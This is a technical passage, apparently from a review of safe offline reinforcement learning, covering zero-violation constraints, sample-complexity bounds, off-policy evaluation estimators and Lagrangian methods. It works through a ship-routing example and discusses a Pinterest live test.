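The simplest way to forbid violations, setting κ to 0 in a method built for average-cost constraints, fails because a learned critic hardly ever outputs exactly zero. With κ at 10, an error of 0.01 matters only for policies right at the limit, but every perfectly safe policy is at the limit when κ is 0, so any positive error makes it look unsafe.

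Methods that adjust λ during training have a further problem when κ is zero. They raise λ when the predicted cost is above κ and lower it when the cost is below. A non-negative prediction can't be below zero, so λ never comes down. It keeps growing until the reward hardly affects the policy.

A small tolerance does not solve the problem either. In a navigation task, Zheng and colleagues counted a state as safe if its predicted cost was at most 0.001, but the region classified as unsafe was still much too large. They also compared two versions of their method on eight tasks. One used an ordinary cost critic to decide which states were feasible, and the other used a feasibility critic, whose output can be clearly negative for safe states. The version with the cost critic earned less reward in all eight tasks, with a normalised average of −0.03 against 0.39.

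The stricter test lowered reward without generally improving safety, since cost was higher in six of the eight tasks and exceeded the limit in two. When nearly every state counts as infeasible, the label no longer separates dangerous states from harmless ones. Zheng and colleagues were testing a component of their own method, which calls for some caution, but the loss of reward is large and appears in every task.

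### Reward, safety and closeness to the data

Any two of the offline learner's three aims can conflict. Pushing predicted danger lower moves the policy towards the middle of the safe region even when the state is already safe, and this can reduce reward. For this reason, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) leaves that push out of its training objective.

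Staying close to the data lowers reward when the best safe action is missing from the log. Suppose a fourth route through the anchorage earns 8 and never comes too close to another vessel, but no captain has taken it. The best reward under the hard constraint is 8, while a learner that stays with the recorded routes gets 4. The learner has no good way to do better, because it can't distinguish this route from another unrecorded one that ends in a collision.

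Staying close to the behaviour policy doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy's expected cost is at most the behaviour policy's cost plus a term that depends on the distance between the two. If the captains often came too close to other vessels, the bound allows the learner to do the same. The extra term can also be large. Whenever the behaviour policy's actions do not look better on cost than the new policy's own, the term is at least c_max√(2ε)/(1 − γ)², where c_max is the largest cost per step and ε is the allowed Kullback–Leibler divergence. With c_max at 1, γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.0001, it comes to about 141, although the discounted cost can never exceed 100. Guo and colleagues interpret the result as a guarantee that the new policy is at least as safe as the behaviour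 policy, which seems too generous unless ε is tiny.

In their analysis of training, the bound on violations also includes an error term from evaluating policies with offline data. More training steps shrink the rest of the bound but leave this term unchanged.

If the behaviour policy is so careful that the log contains no violations, every recorded cost is zero, and a critic can fit the data perfectly by predicting zero everywhere. Xue and colleagues study this case. Their learner has to use a separate description of the constraint because it cannot learn from the log alone what is dangerous.

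The three aims also interact in ways that make a cost limit hard to use. Zheng and colleagues tried three limits in each of three environments and found that most methods for average-cost constraints were highly sensitive to the choice. In some cases, a lower limit led to a higher actual cost. They did not isolate the cause, but it may be that few logged episodes meet a very low limit, so the learner has to extrapolate more, while a larger λ gives the cost critic's errors more influence. Three environments are a small sample, but they are enough to show that an engineer can't count on a stricter limit to make an offline policy safer.

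Searching for λ may require data that the log lacks. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, point out that a method which adjusts λ must estimate the cost of every policy it tries before reaching the final one. For the ship, an early policy with a low λ would head straight through the anchorage. If the log has few such passages, the cost estimate is poor and λ moves by the wrong amount, even if the log covers the final route well. Without a constraint, a learner can avoid this problem by being pessimistic about policies that the data do not support.

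### How much more data zero violation needs

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compare two versions of the constrained problem. In both, the learner must find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best. The relaxed version lets the expected cost exceed the limit κ by up to ε, while the strict version allows no excess. They assume a simulator that samples a next state for any state and action the learner chooses.

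Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the relaxed version takes SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, the same as learning with no constraint. The strict version takes SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²), and Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The *Slater constant* ζ is the amount of slack the safest policy has, which is κ minus the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve.

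The extra factor comes from the safety margin. To avoid violations despite estimation error, the learner must aim for a cost slightly below the limit. Total reward can differ by up to 1/(1 − γ) between policies, so in the worst case the frontier rises by that much over the ζ units of cost below the limit. A margin of m can then reduce reward by about m/((1 − γ)ζ). To lose no more than ε in reward, the learner must keep the margin to about ε(1 − γ)ζ, which requires estimating costs to within that amount.

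For example, let γ be 0.99, ε be 1 and κ be 10, and suppose the safest policy has no cost, so that ζ is also 10. The margin is 0.1. The relaxed version only needs estimates accurate to about 1, so the strict version needs ten times the accuracy, which takes about 100 times as many samples. If κ falls to 1, that factor rises to 10,000. At κ = 0 there is no slack, and the formula gives no finite value.

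*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) finds the same pattern for learners that gather their own data by trial and error. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) has a 1/ζ² factor for systems that run indefinitely, again with a simulator. With several constraints, as in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), the slack is the largest margin that a single policy can keep on all of them at once, so adding a constraint can reduce the slack but never increase it.

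The closest offline counterpart is *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022). Its method needs no simulator, but the amount of data it needs depends on a coverage coefficient, C*. Roughly, C* is the largest ratio of how often the best policy takes an action in some state to how often that state and action appear together in the log. If the best policy spends 20 per cent of its time on a manoeuvre that makes up 0.1 per cent of the log, C* is at least 200, and the method needs at least 200 times as much data as it would if the log matched the best policy exactly.

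| Result | Source of data | Samples if a small violation is allowed | Samples if none is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | Simulator | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) |
| *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* | Trial and error | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) |
| Ko and colleagues | Fixed log | Proportional to 1/ε² | No result |
| Chen and colleagues | Fixed log | No separate result | (S + 1)C*/((1 − γ)⁴φ²ε²) |

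The formula in the last row is for a single constraint, and φ = (1 − γ)ζ is the slack as a fraction of the largest possible return. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) also reaches a rate of 1/ε² from a log that covers only part of the problem.

Chen and colleagues' lower bound does not contain φ, so it does not show whether an offline learner needs more data when the slack is small. The learner probably does, because anyone with a simulator could generate a log of this kind, and the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues would then apply. The offline result also assumes that the logged steps are independent draws and that the learner knows φ and an upper limit on C*. Real logs consist of long passages in which each step resembles the last. For a log that is one long trajectory, the amount of data Chen and colleagues require grows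 with the square of the time the system takes to become nearly independent of its starting point.

"No violation" in the table means that the expected cost stays within κ, so single episodes may still exceed it. These results therefore apply to average-cost constraints. Setting κ to 0 does not extend them to hard constraints, because it leaves no slack. Chen and colleagues prove that without slack, every algorithm faces some problem where its expected violation shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data, so four times the data halves the violation but does not remove it. Their proof covers constraints in general, including ones where good and bad steps can offset each other, so it doesn't show that hard constraints in particular are impossible to learn.

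Shi and colleagues show that a learner can satisfy a hard constraint at every step if it has the prior knowledge described earlier. A safety margin, Δ_c, then acts much like slack. In the worst case, any algorithm loses reward at least proportional to 1/Δ_c² during learning, so halving the margin quadruples this minimum loss. The result applies to online learning, where the learner can keep collecting data about the transitions it is unsure of.

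## How can the frontier be estimated from logged data?

The quickest estimate of the frontier uses nothing but the totals of the logged episodes, which the literature calls trajectories. Liu and colleagues define the *dataset frontier* as the highest reward return among logged trajectories whose cost return is within a limit κ:

PF(κ) = max R(τ) over logged trajectories with C(τ) ≤ κ

The *inverse frontier* covers the trajectories on the other side of the limit:

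IPF(κ) = max R(τ) over logged trajectories with C(τ) ≥ κ

A dataset is *ε-reducible* at κ if PF(κ) = IPF(κ) + ε. In other words, ε is how much more the best trajectory within the limit earns than the best one beyond it, and it can be negative. Take a log of six trajectories:

| Trajectory | Reward return | Cost return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 55 | 6 |
| 3 | 60 | 9 |
| 4 | 50 | 12 |
| 5 | 85 | 14 |
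| 6 | 90 | 25 |

With κ at 10, PF is 60 (trajectory 3) and IPF is 90 (trajectory 6), so ε is −30. Removing trajectories 5 and 6 leaves only trajectory 4 beyond the limit, so IPF falls to 50 and ε rises to +10.

When ε is negative, a learner that pursues reward alone will probably break the limit, because the highest-earning examples in the log break it. When ε is positive, the same learner may stay within the limit although its training takes no account of cost. Liu and colleagues therefore conjecture that a problem gets harder as ε gets smaller. They tested this on two simulated robots, an ant and a drone, that earn reward for running fast. For each robot they made a reduced dataset by deleting the trajectories that exceeded the limit and earned more than those at the limit. They then trained three ordinary offline learners on the full and reduced data. BCQ and BEAR keep their actions close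 to the logged ones, and Decision Transformer predicts the next action from recent history and a requested reward return. None of them considers cost. The table gives each policy's average cost as a multiple of the limit:

| Learner | Ant, full data | Ant, reduced | Drone, full data | Drone, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 2.47 | 0.91 | 4.69 | 1.03 |
| BCQ | 5.39 | 1.19 | 3.01 | 0.51 |
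| BEAR | 1.69 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

One of six policies met the average-cost limit with the full data, and four of six met it with the reduced data. This fits the conjecture, but the test is fairly weak because deleting the high-cost, high-reward trajectories also removes much of the high-cost behaviour that a learner could copy. Liu and colleagues add that ε is comparable only within one task. The drone's full dataset has a lower ε, as a fraction of the highest return, than the ant's, but that does not make the drone's task harder.

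### Lucky trajectories and missing combinations

The dataset frontier can be too high because it reflects a policy's luckiest episode. Suppose a reckless route always earns 90. Its cost is 30 on nine voyages in ten and 0 on the other, when the anchorage happens to be empty. A log of 50 such voyages will almost certainly include a few with no cost, so PF(10) and PF(0) will both be at least 90, even though the route's average cost is 27. The value of PF(0) is more worrying for a hard constraint, because it comes from a policy that violates the constraint on nine voyages in ten.

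Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and tried to reduce its effect on their learner, the constrained decision transformer. They relabelled between 0.1 and 2 per cent of the drone's high-cost trajectories as low-cost, then filtered out trajectories from sparse parts of the reward–cost plot. The learner's average cost stayed within the limit at every relabelling rate except 2 per cent, where it reached 1.32 times the limit. The filter also removed some genuine trajectories, which is hard to avoid because the frontier is the edge of the data, where trajectories are often sparse anyway.

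The dataset frontier can also be too low, because a policy may combine parts of several trajectories. Suppose trajectories 2 and 3 pass through the same state halfway. Trajectory 2 earns a reward of 30 with zero cost before that state, and 25 with a cost of 6 after it. Trajectory 3 earns 20 with a cost of 9 before it, and 40 with zero cost after it. A policy that follows trajectory 2 to the shared state and then switches to trajectory 3 earns 70 with zero cost, while PF(0) is only 40.

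If the limit applies to average cost, mixing whole trajectories also does better. A policy that reproduces trajectory 5 on five of every seven voyages and trajectory 1 on the other two has an average cost of 10 and an average reward of about 72, compared with 60 for PF(10).

So the dataset frontier is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what the best policy can achieve. Liu and colleagues treat it as a lower bound, but they assume that some policy can reliably reproduce every logged trajectory, and the reckless route violates that assumption.

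### Reweighting the log

Going beyond the logged totals requires *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates the reward and cost of a policy that nobody has run. The simplest case has one decision per episode, like the ship's choice of route at the fork.

*Inverse propensity weighting* corrects for how often the behaviour policy took each action. For n logged rows, the estimate is:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ rᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / π_β(aᵢ|sᵢ)

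An action that the new policy takes twice as often as the old one counts double. Replacing the reward rᵢ with the cost cᵢ gives the expected cost. In *IMO3*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) write rᵢ as a list with one entry per objective and use the same weights for every objective.

Suppose the recorded captains took route A (reward 4, cost 0) 75 per cent of the time and route C (reward 10, cost 5) 25 per cent of the time. The new policy takes each route half the time, and the log has four rows:

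| Row | Route | Weight | Reward | Cost | Weight × reward | Weight × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 | 4 | 0 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 0.67 | 4 | 0 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 0.67 | 4 | 0 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 4 | C | 0.5/0.25 = 2 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Average | | | | | 7 | 2.5 |

Both averages are exactly right only because the four rows happen to contain the two routes in the expected proportions. About 32 per cent of such logs contain no voyage on route C. The estimated reward is then 2.67 and the estimated cost is 0, so a policy that comes too close to other vessels on half its voyages appears never to do so. If two of the four rows are on route C, the estimates are 11.33 and 5, although no route earns as much as 11.33. The method is right on average over many logs, but its estimates from a single log can be far off.

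The average weight should be close to 1, so a value well below 1 gives some warning. In the log without route C it is only 0.67, a sign that the log contains too little of something the new policy often does.

Estimates of a new policy's value become noisier as it favours actions that are rarer in the logged data. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, derive the variance of the estimate for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. If the behaviour policy takes that action with probability p, the variance includes a term proportional to (1 − p)/p. This factor is 1 when p is 0.5 and 99 when p is 0.01, and if p is zero, collecting more data with the same behaviour policy does not help.

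A common way to reduce the variance is to clip the weights at some maximum M. Clipping also lowers the estimate, which is dangerous for the constraint cost because a policy that exceeds the limit can appear to meet it. With M at 10, a violation with a weight of 50 counts for only a fifth as much as it should.

The method also needs the behaviour policy's probabilities. A website that randomises its own recommendations can record them, but an analyst has to estimate the captains' probabilities. If captains take a route 1 per cent of the time and the analyst estimates 2 per cent, every weight for that route is half what it should be, and so is the route's contribution to the estimated cost.

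### Adding a model of the outcome

The *direct method* fits a model r̂(s,a) of the reward for each action and averages its predictions over the actions that the new policy would take, so it needs no weights. Its variance is low, but the model may fit poorly for the actions the new policy chooses, because the fitting doesn't take that policy into account.

The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the model and uses the weighted log to correct it:

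V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [ r̂(sᵢ,π) + wᵢ (rᵢ − r̂(sᵢ,aᵢ)) ]

Here r̂(sᵢ,π) is the model's average prediction over the new policy's actions. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 5 and a cost of 0 for route A, and a reward of 9 and a cost of 4 for route C. Each of these is wrong by at most 1. The true values for the new policy are still 7 and 2.5:

| Voyages on route C, out of four | Reward, weighting only | Reward, doubly robust | Cost, weighting only | Cost, doubly robust |
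|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 | 6.33 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 11.33 | 7.67 | 5 | 3 |

The weights now multiply the model's errors instead of the full rewards, so chance variation in the log distorts the estimate less. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is the average product of the model's error and the relative error in the probabilities. The bias is therefore zero if either error is zero, which is where the name comes from. If the model is off by 1 and the weights are half what they should be, the bias is 0.5.

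In 2011, Dudík and colleagues tested the three estimators on nine public classification datasets. They revealed the result of one randomly chosen label per example and repeated this 500 times. The direct method had by far the largest bias. The other two were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates varied less. A longer paper, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015), concludes that the doubly robust estimator "virtually always improves" on plain weighting. However, the 2011 tests had good coverage by design, since every label was equally likely to be chosen and the probabilities were known.

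When coverage is poor, the estimator is only as accurate as its model. If no logged voyage took route C, the data cannot correct the model's prediction for that route, so a model that predicts no cost there will produce an estimated cost of zero.

### Fitted Q-evaluation for longer episodes

Weighting quickly becomes unreliable as episodes get longer, because the weights of the separate steps multiply. Suppose the new policy is deterministic, and at each step the behaviour policy takes the same action half the time. Over 20 steps, about one logged trajectory in a million matches the new policy throughout. That trajectory has a weight of about a million, and all the others have a weight of zero. A passage through the Singapore Strait has about 400 steps, so a full match would be far rarer.

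Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, proposed *fitted Q-evaluation*, which needs neither weights nor the behaviour policy's probabilities. It trains a critic for the policy under evaluation. To estimate cost, it starts with a critic Q₀ that predicts zero everywhere, say, and computes a target for each logged step (s, a, c, s′):

y = c + γ Qₖ₋₁(s′, π(s′))

Each target is the recorded cost plus the discounted cost that the previous critic predicts for following the new policy from the next state onward. An ordinary regression then fits the next critic, Qₖ, to these targets, and the cycle repeats. If a collision happens two steps after a turn, Q₁ predicts cost only at the collision, Q₂ also predicts it one step earlier, and Q₃ also predicts it at the turn. After enough cycles, the average of Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over starting states s₀ is the estimated cost return.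 A second run with rewards in place of costs estimates the reward return.

Le and colleagues compared fitted Q evaluation with importance weighting and two doubly robust methods at estimating the constraint cost of one selected policy in each of two tasks. On a small grid where the agent must avoid holes in the ice, fitted Q evaluation did about as well as the doubly robust methods. In a car-racing game with image input, it was clearly more accurate. They drew 30 random subsets of the data at each size to check that the result did not depend on one particular sample, but the comparison covered only two policies.

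The estimate is most vulnerable at π(s′), the new policy's next action, because that action may be missing from the log. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (2026) points out that the regression can fit every logged step closely and still be badly wrong about that action. The error then passes into the next round's target.

Discounting normally shrinks such errors, by 1 per cent a round if γ is 0.99. But suppose the regression also magnifies them by 10 per cent when it extrapolates to states that are rare in the log. Each round then multiplies the error by about 1.09, so after 100 rounds it is about 5,000 times larger. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021) shows that errors can grow exponentially in this way even when the critic is flexible enough to represent the true values. One condition that prevents this is *completeness*,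 which requires that the critic can also represent the regression target computed from any critic that could arise during training.

*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (Kallus, 2025) traces the instability to the regression, which fits best where the log has the most data rather than in the states the new policy visits most. The paper weights each logged step by how often the new policy would visit it relative to the logging policy. If the weights are exact, this removes the need for Bellman completeness, but the weights depend on coverage, so they can't make up for states missing from the log.

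Le and colleagues show that if the critic can represent everything it needs to and training runs long enough, the error in the cost return is at most √(γβ) · e/(1 − γ)^1.5, where e is the regression error and β measures how much more often a policy could visit some state and action than the log does. With γ at 0.99 and perfect coverage (β = 1), a regression error of 0.01 allows an error of about 10 in the cost return, which is as large as the whole cost limit in Liu and colleagues' tests. With β at 100, it allows an error of about 100. These are worst cases, and the car-racing result suggests that errors can be much smaller in practice. But in a problem that works like a combination lock, where only one sequence of actions reaches the end, β grows without limit as the sequence gets longer, and the amount of data needed grows exponentially.

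*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) found the same weakness in experiments. Even with critics trained from scratch on separate data, the learned policy could not move far from the behaviour policy before distribution shift made the evaluation unreliable. To guard against this, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025), a study of ventilators in intensive care, scores each saved version of a policy by how closely its actions resemble those in the data. It keeps the top 10 per cent, then picks the one with the highest estimate from fitted Q-evaluation. This probably discards some good policies, but it stops a policy from being chosen for a high estimate that the data don't support.

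### Drawing the curve

With an estimator in hand, drawing a frontier takes three steps:

1. Choose a range of penalty weights λ, or of cost limits κ, and train a policy for each.
2. Estimate the reward and the cost of every policy, on data that played no part in training it.
3. Plot the pairs and drop every policy that another one dominates.

Wang and colleagues generate their candidates by drawing weights at random and finding the best policy for each draw. If a policy can have separate action probabilities for every context, finding the best one is a linear programme under any of the three one-step estimators. A sweep over weights can't find a policy like the ship's route B, while a sweep over limits needs accurate cost estimates during training as well as afterwards.

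The third step can produce an apparent trade-off between reward and cost where none exists. Suppose 25 policies all have a true reward of 10 and a true cost of 10, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest reward estimate will be about 12 on average, and the lowest cost estimate about 8. Dropping the dominated policies will leave about four points on average. Among these, a higher estimated reward will always come with a higher estimated cost, because otherwise one policy would dominate another. In practice the effect is smaller, because all the estimates come from the same log and so share some of their error.

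The best-looking of many noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate, an effect called the *winner's curse*. It also affects a single policy if the same data are used to train and evaluate it, because training favours actions whose recorded results were better than usual. For this reason, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) requires that the policy not depend on the samples used to evaluate it.

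Splitting the data solves only part of the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that the overestimate remains after the split when the predictive model is biased. Suppose captains cut through the anchorage only in clear weather, and the log does not record visibility. A model fitted to either half of the log will underestimate the danger of that route. A policy trained on the first half will therefore favour the route, and evaluating it with a model fitted to the second half will not reveal the error.

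Picking the best of 25 policies on the held-out data also brings back the winner's curse, even if each estimate was unbiased before the comparison. One solution is to set aside another part of the log and use it only after the choice is final. Another is to widen the margins of error so that they hold for all the candidates at once. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) gives a joint bound whose main term grows with the square root of log(3mk/(2δ)), for m policies, k outcomes and an accepted error rate δ. With δ at 5 per cent, going from one policy and one outcome to 25 policies and two outcomes widens that term by about 47 per cent. That seems a modest increase for so many comparisons, though it can be enough to hide a small improvement.

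### A cautious frontier

With margins of error available, the question is which end of each interval to plot. Suppose the cost limit is 10 and there are two candidates:

| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| X | 12 ± 3 | 8 ± 4 |
| Y | 10 ± 1 | 8 ± 1 |

On the plain estimates, X dominates Y. The cautious comparison uses the lower end of the interval for reward and the upper end for cost, to avoid overstating reward or understating danger. Both policies then have a reward of 9, but X's cost of 12 exceeds the limit, while Y's cost of 9 does not. Using the lower end for both measures would give X a cost of 4, making it look safer because its cost is uncertain. For a hard constraint, the upper end of a statistical interval is always above zero, so this comparison can rank policies by risk but can't show that any of them is free of violations.

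Alizadeh, Bhargava and colleagues (2023), in *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization*, introduced this correction for finding a whole set of trade-offs. Earlier work had used pessimism with several objectives, but only when somebody had fixed the weights in advance. Their method covers one-step decisions. For each policy and objective it takes the inverse propensity estimate and subtracts a margin. If the new policy's probabilities are at most M times the behaviour policy's, the margin is at most:

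βσM/√n

Here σ measures the noise in the rewards, n is the number of logged rows, and β (unrelated to the coverage measure above) sets the degree of caution. All objectives lie between 0 and 1 and higher is better, so a cost has to be entered as 1 minus the cost. A lower bound on that objective then gives an upper bound on the cost. With β at 3, σ at 0.5 and 10,000 rows, the margin is 0.06 when M is 4 and 0.6 when M is 40. A margin of 0.6 covers more than half the scale, so the policy is unlikely to be chosen.

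The method then searches for the set of policies with the largest hypervolume, using the lower bounds in place of the plain estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues prove a guarantee for each version. With plain estimates, the possible loss depends on the uncertainty about both the best set and the set that the search returned. The uncertainty about the returned set can be very large, because a search for high estimates tends to select policies with large estimation errors. For example, a policy could have estimates near 1 on every objective and true values near 0. With lower bounds, the possible loss depends only on the uncertainty about the best set, so the guarantee is useful when the log covers good policies well, even if it covers everything else badly.

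The experiments used standard optimisation problems turned into simulated decisions with 20 possible actions. The behaviour policy took near-optimal actions 90 per cent of the time and random ones otherwise. The pessimistic version of the method consistently recovered more of the best achievable hypervolume than the plain version and four other methods. Its advantage disappeared as the behaviour policy became uniformly random, because every policy then has a similar margin and subtracting it hardly changes the ranking.

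The experiments used β = 0.2, which had worked well in early trials. The theoretical lower bound on the probability that a margin holds is 1 − 2exp(−β²/2), which is negative when β is 0.2, so these margins guaranteed nothing. They improved the choice of policies, but the resulting curve can't be read as values that the policies will probably reach, because that would require much larger margins.

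### Pinterest's sweep and its live test

The steps above are easiest to check where a company can run the chosen policies afterwards. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test at Pinterest, where people save images, called Pins, to boards. The home page ranks Pins by a weighted sum of predicted responses. Saves and "related impressions", in which a user sees a Pin in the context of related Pins, account for almost 90 per cent of the score. The company wanted to raise one without reducing the other, so a fall in either acts much like a broken limit, although neither response measures violations.

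For each request, the policy chooses one of 49 pairs of ranking weights, made from seven values for saves and seven for related impressions. To collect data, Pinterest gave up to 1.25 per cent of requests a pair chosen uniformly at random. The drawback is that many random pairs are worse than the usual one. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas and Persson, 2026) explains that concentrating the log on high-reward actions reduces variance but risks missing actions that a later policy may take.

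Zhou and colleagues trained one network on 14 days of these logs to predict the chance of at least one save and of at least one related impression. Each value of α between 0 and 1 defines a policy that, for each request, picks the pair of ranking weights that maximizes α × (predicted related impression) + (1 − α) × (predicted save). Changing α doesn't require retraining, so they could evaluate 25 values of α on another seven days of random logs.

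Their estimator averages the results of the requests where the random pair happened to match the policy's choice. With 49 equally likely pairs, that is about one request in 49. It is inverse propensity weighting in a simple form, in which every match has the same weight and the sum is divided by the total weight instead of the number of rows. They then dropped the dominated policies and chose three from the remaining frontier for a live test, in which each policy served 1 per cent of the home page's traffic for two weeks. All figures are changes relative to the existing fixed weights:

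| α | Saves, offline | Saves, live | Related impressions, offline | Related impressions, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

The offline estimates ranked the three policies correctly on both measures, but Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the offline frontier reliably predicts live results is too strong. The correlations they report, 0.999 for saves and 0.986 for related impressions, each rest on three points, and a correlation would be just as high if every live result were a quarter of its prediction or lower by a constant amount. Four of the six offline figures were too optimistic. The largest predicted gain in related impressions was 1.18 per cent, but the live gain was 0.30 per cent, and the middle policy had a very slight loss instead of its predicted gain.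 The winner's curse may explain part of this. The offline measure also counts at most one save and one related impression per request, which would matter if the live figures count them all.

A second live test set α separately for three groups of users, and the differences were larger. For saves, the results in two of the groups were:

| Policy | Casual users, offline | Casual users, live | Least active users, offline | Least active users, live |
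|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours saves | +10.34% | +7.62% | +4.87% | +1.70% |
| Balanced | +5.04% | +3.36% | +3.12% | −1.42% |
| Favours related impressions | +2.36% | +1.90% | +0.70% | −2.44% |

Among the least active users, two of the three predicted gains turned out to be losses, yet the correlation was 0.929. The third group, people who save often, had the same α in all three versions of the test, so any difference between versions in that group is noise. Their live change in saves ranged from −0.11 to +0.36 per cent. Noise of that size could explain the middle policy's small loss in the first test, but probably not an error of three to five points, unless the least active group is much noisier. The frequent savers' related impressions fell by 0.20 to 0.33 per cent in all three versions, although the offline prediction was a rise of 0.75 per cent.

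Pinterest also checked whether the gains came from choosing weights for each request or just from better weights overall. Fixed weights equal to the policy's averages reduced saves by 0.24 per cent, while the policy raised them by 0.12 per cent. So the best trade-off differs between requests, and a sweep over fixed weights would have produced a lower frontier.

Logged data are rarely this good. The probabilities were known exactly, every action had equal coverage, each episode had only one step, and the data came from the same service a short time before. The offline frontier was good enough to choose which policies to try, but not to tell whether a small predicted gain was actually a loss. Zhou and colleagues say they tested only policies with no predicted loss on either measure, although the policy with α at 0.17 had a predicted loss of 0.30 per cent in related impressions. The policy with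 α at 0.21 passed that rule, with a point estimate of +0.41 per cent. Applying the rule to a lower bound would have excluded it if the margin of error had been wider than 0.41 points, but the published offline figures do not include margins of error.

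## How do methods that limit average cost work, and where do they fail?

Most methods for average-cost constraints search for the policy and the Lagrange multiplier λ at the same time. They score each policy by R − λ(C − κ), as in the ship example, where R is the policy's reward and C − κ is its average cost minus the limit. If a policy exceeds the limit, a large enough λ makes its score arbitrarily low. If it is within the limit, its score is lowest when λ is zero, where it equals the policy's reward. So the policy with the highest worst-case score over λ is the one that earns the most reward within the limit.

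A learner usually works in the other order, finding the best policy for the current λ and then adjusting λ. Both orders lead to the same answer if the learner may mix policies and at least one policy costs strictly less than κ. The slope of the score in λ is −(C − κ), so a step downhill gives the standard update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − κ))

Here Ĉ is the estimated cost of the current policy and η is the step size. The multiplier λ rises when Ĉ exceeds the cost limit and falls when Ĉ is below it, but never becomes negative.

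### Five rounds with a correct critic, and one with a bad one

The ship's routes A and C have rewards of 4 and 10 and costs of 0 and 5. With a limit of 2, a step size of 0.1 and exact cost estimates, training looks like this:

| Round | λ | Score of A | Score of C (10 − 5λ) | Choice | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 4 | 4.75 | C | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 4 | 3.25 | A | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 4 | 4.25 | C | 1.45 |
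| 4 | 1.45 | 4 | 2.75 | A | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 4 | 3.75 | A | 1.05 |

(Both scores leave out the constant λκ, which does not affect the choice.) After round 5 the cycle repeats. The learner picks C in two rounds out of five, which matches the 40 per cent mixture from the linear programme. But no single round produces a policy with a cost of 2. A program that stops after round 3 returns C, which breaks the limit, so proofs about such training usually concern the average of all the policies rather than the last one.

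Now suppose the cost critic predicts 1.5 for route C, whose true cost is 5. The learner picks C in round 1 as before, but the estimated excess is now −0.5, so λ falls to 1.05 + 0.1 × (1.5 − 2) = 1.00. The lower λ makes C look even better, so the learner picks it again. λ drops by 0.05 each round until the twenty-first update takes it from 0.05 to 0. From then on the learner maximises reward alone, and every voyage costs two and a half times the limit. Because learning is offline, no new voyage corrects the estimate, and λ stays at zero.

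If the critic instead predicts a cost of 2.5 for A and 5 for C, every route seems to exceed the limit, and λ keeps growing, as it does when κ is zero.

The methods below differ mainly in where they get Ĉ and in what they do about its errors.

### A game played on the log

Le and colleagues treated the problem as a repeated game in which one side picks the policy and the other picks λ. Each round has three main steps:

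1. Train a policy on the combined reward r − λc with *fitted Q-iteration*. This works like fitted Q-evaluation, except that each target uses the best next action instead of the action of a given policy.
2. Estimate that policy's reward and cost with fitted Q-evaluation, and average the results with those of earlier rounds.
3. Multiply λ by a factor that depends on the estimated excess, keeping the total of all multipliers at or below a cap B.

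The game ends when neither side could gain more than a small amount ω by changing its choice. The method then returns the mixture of all the policies found so far.

In theory, this can take up to 16B²G²log(m + 1)/ω² rounds, where m is the number of constraints and G is the largest cost per step. With one constraint, G = 1, B = 10 and ω = 0.1, the bound is about 111,000 rounds, each requiring two full training runs and four evaluations. In practice, the gap closed much faster. On the grid with holes in the ice, the mixture always met its limit on falls and matched the reward of an online learner that ignored the holes.

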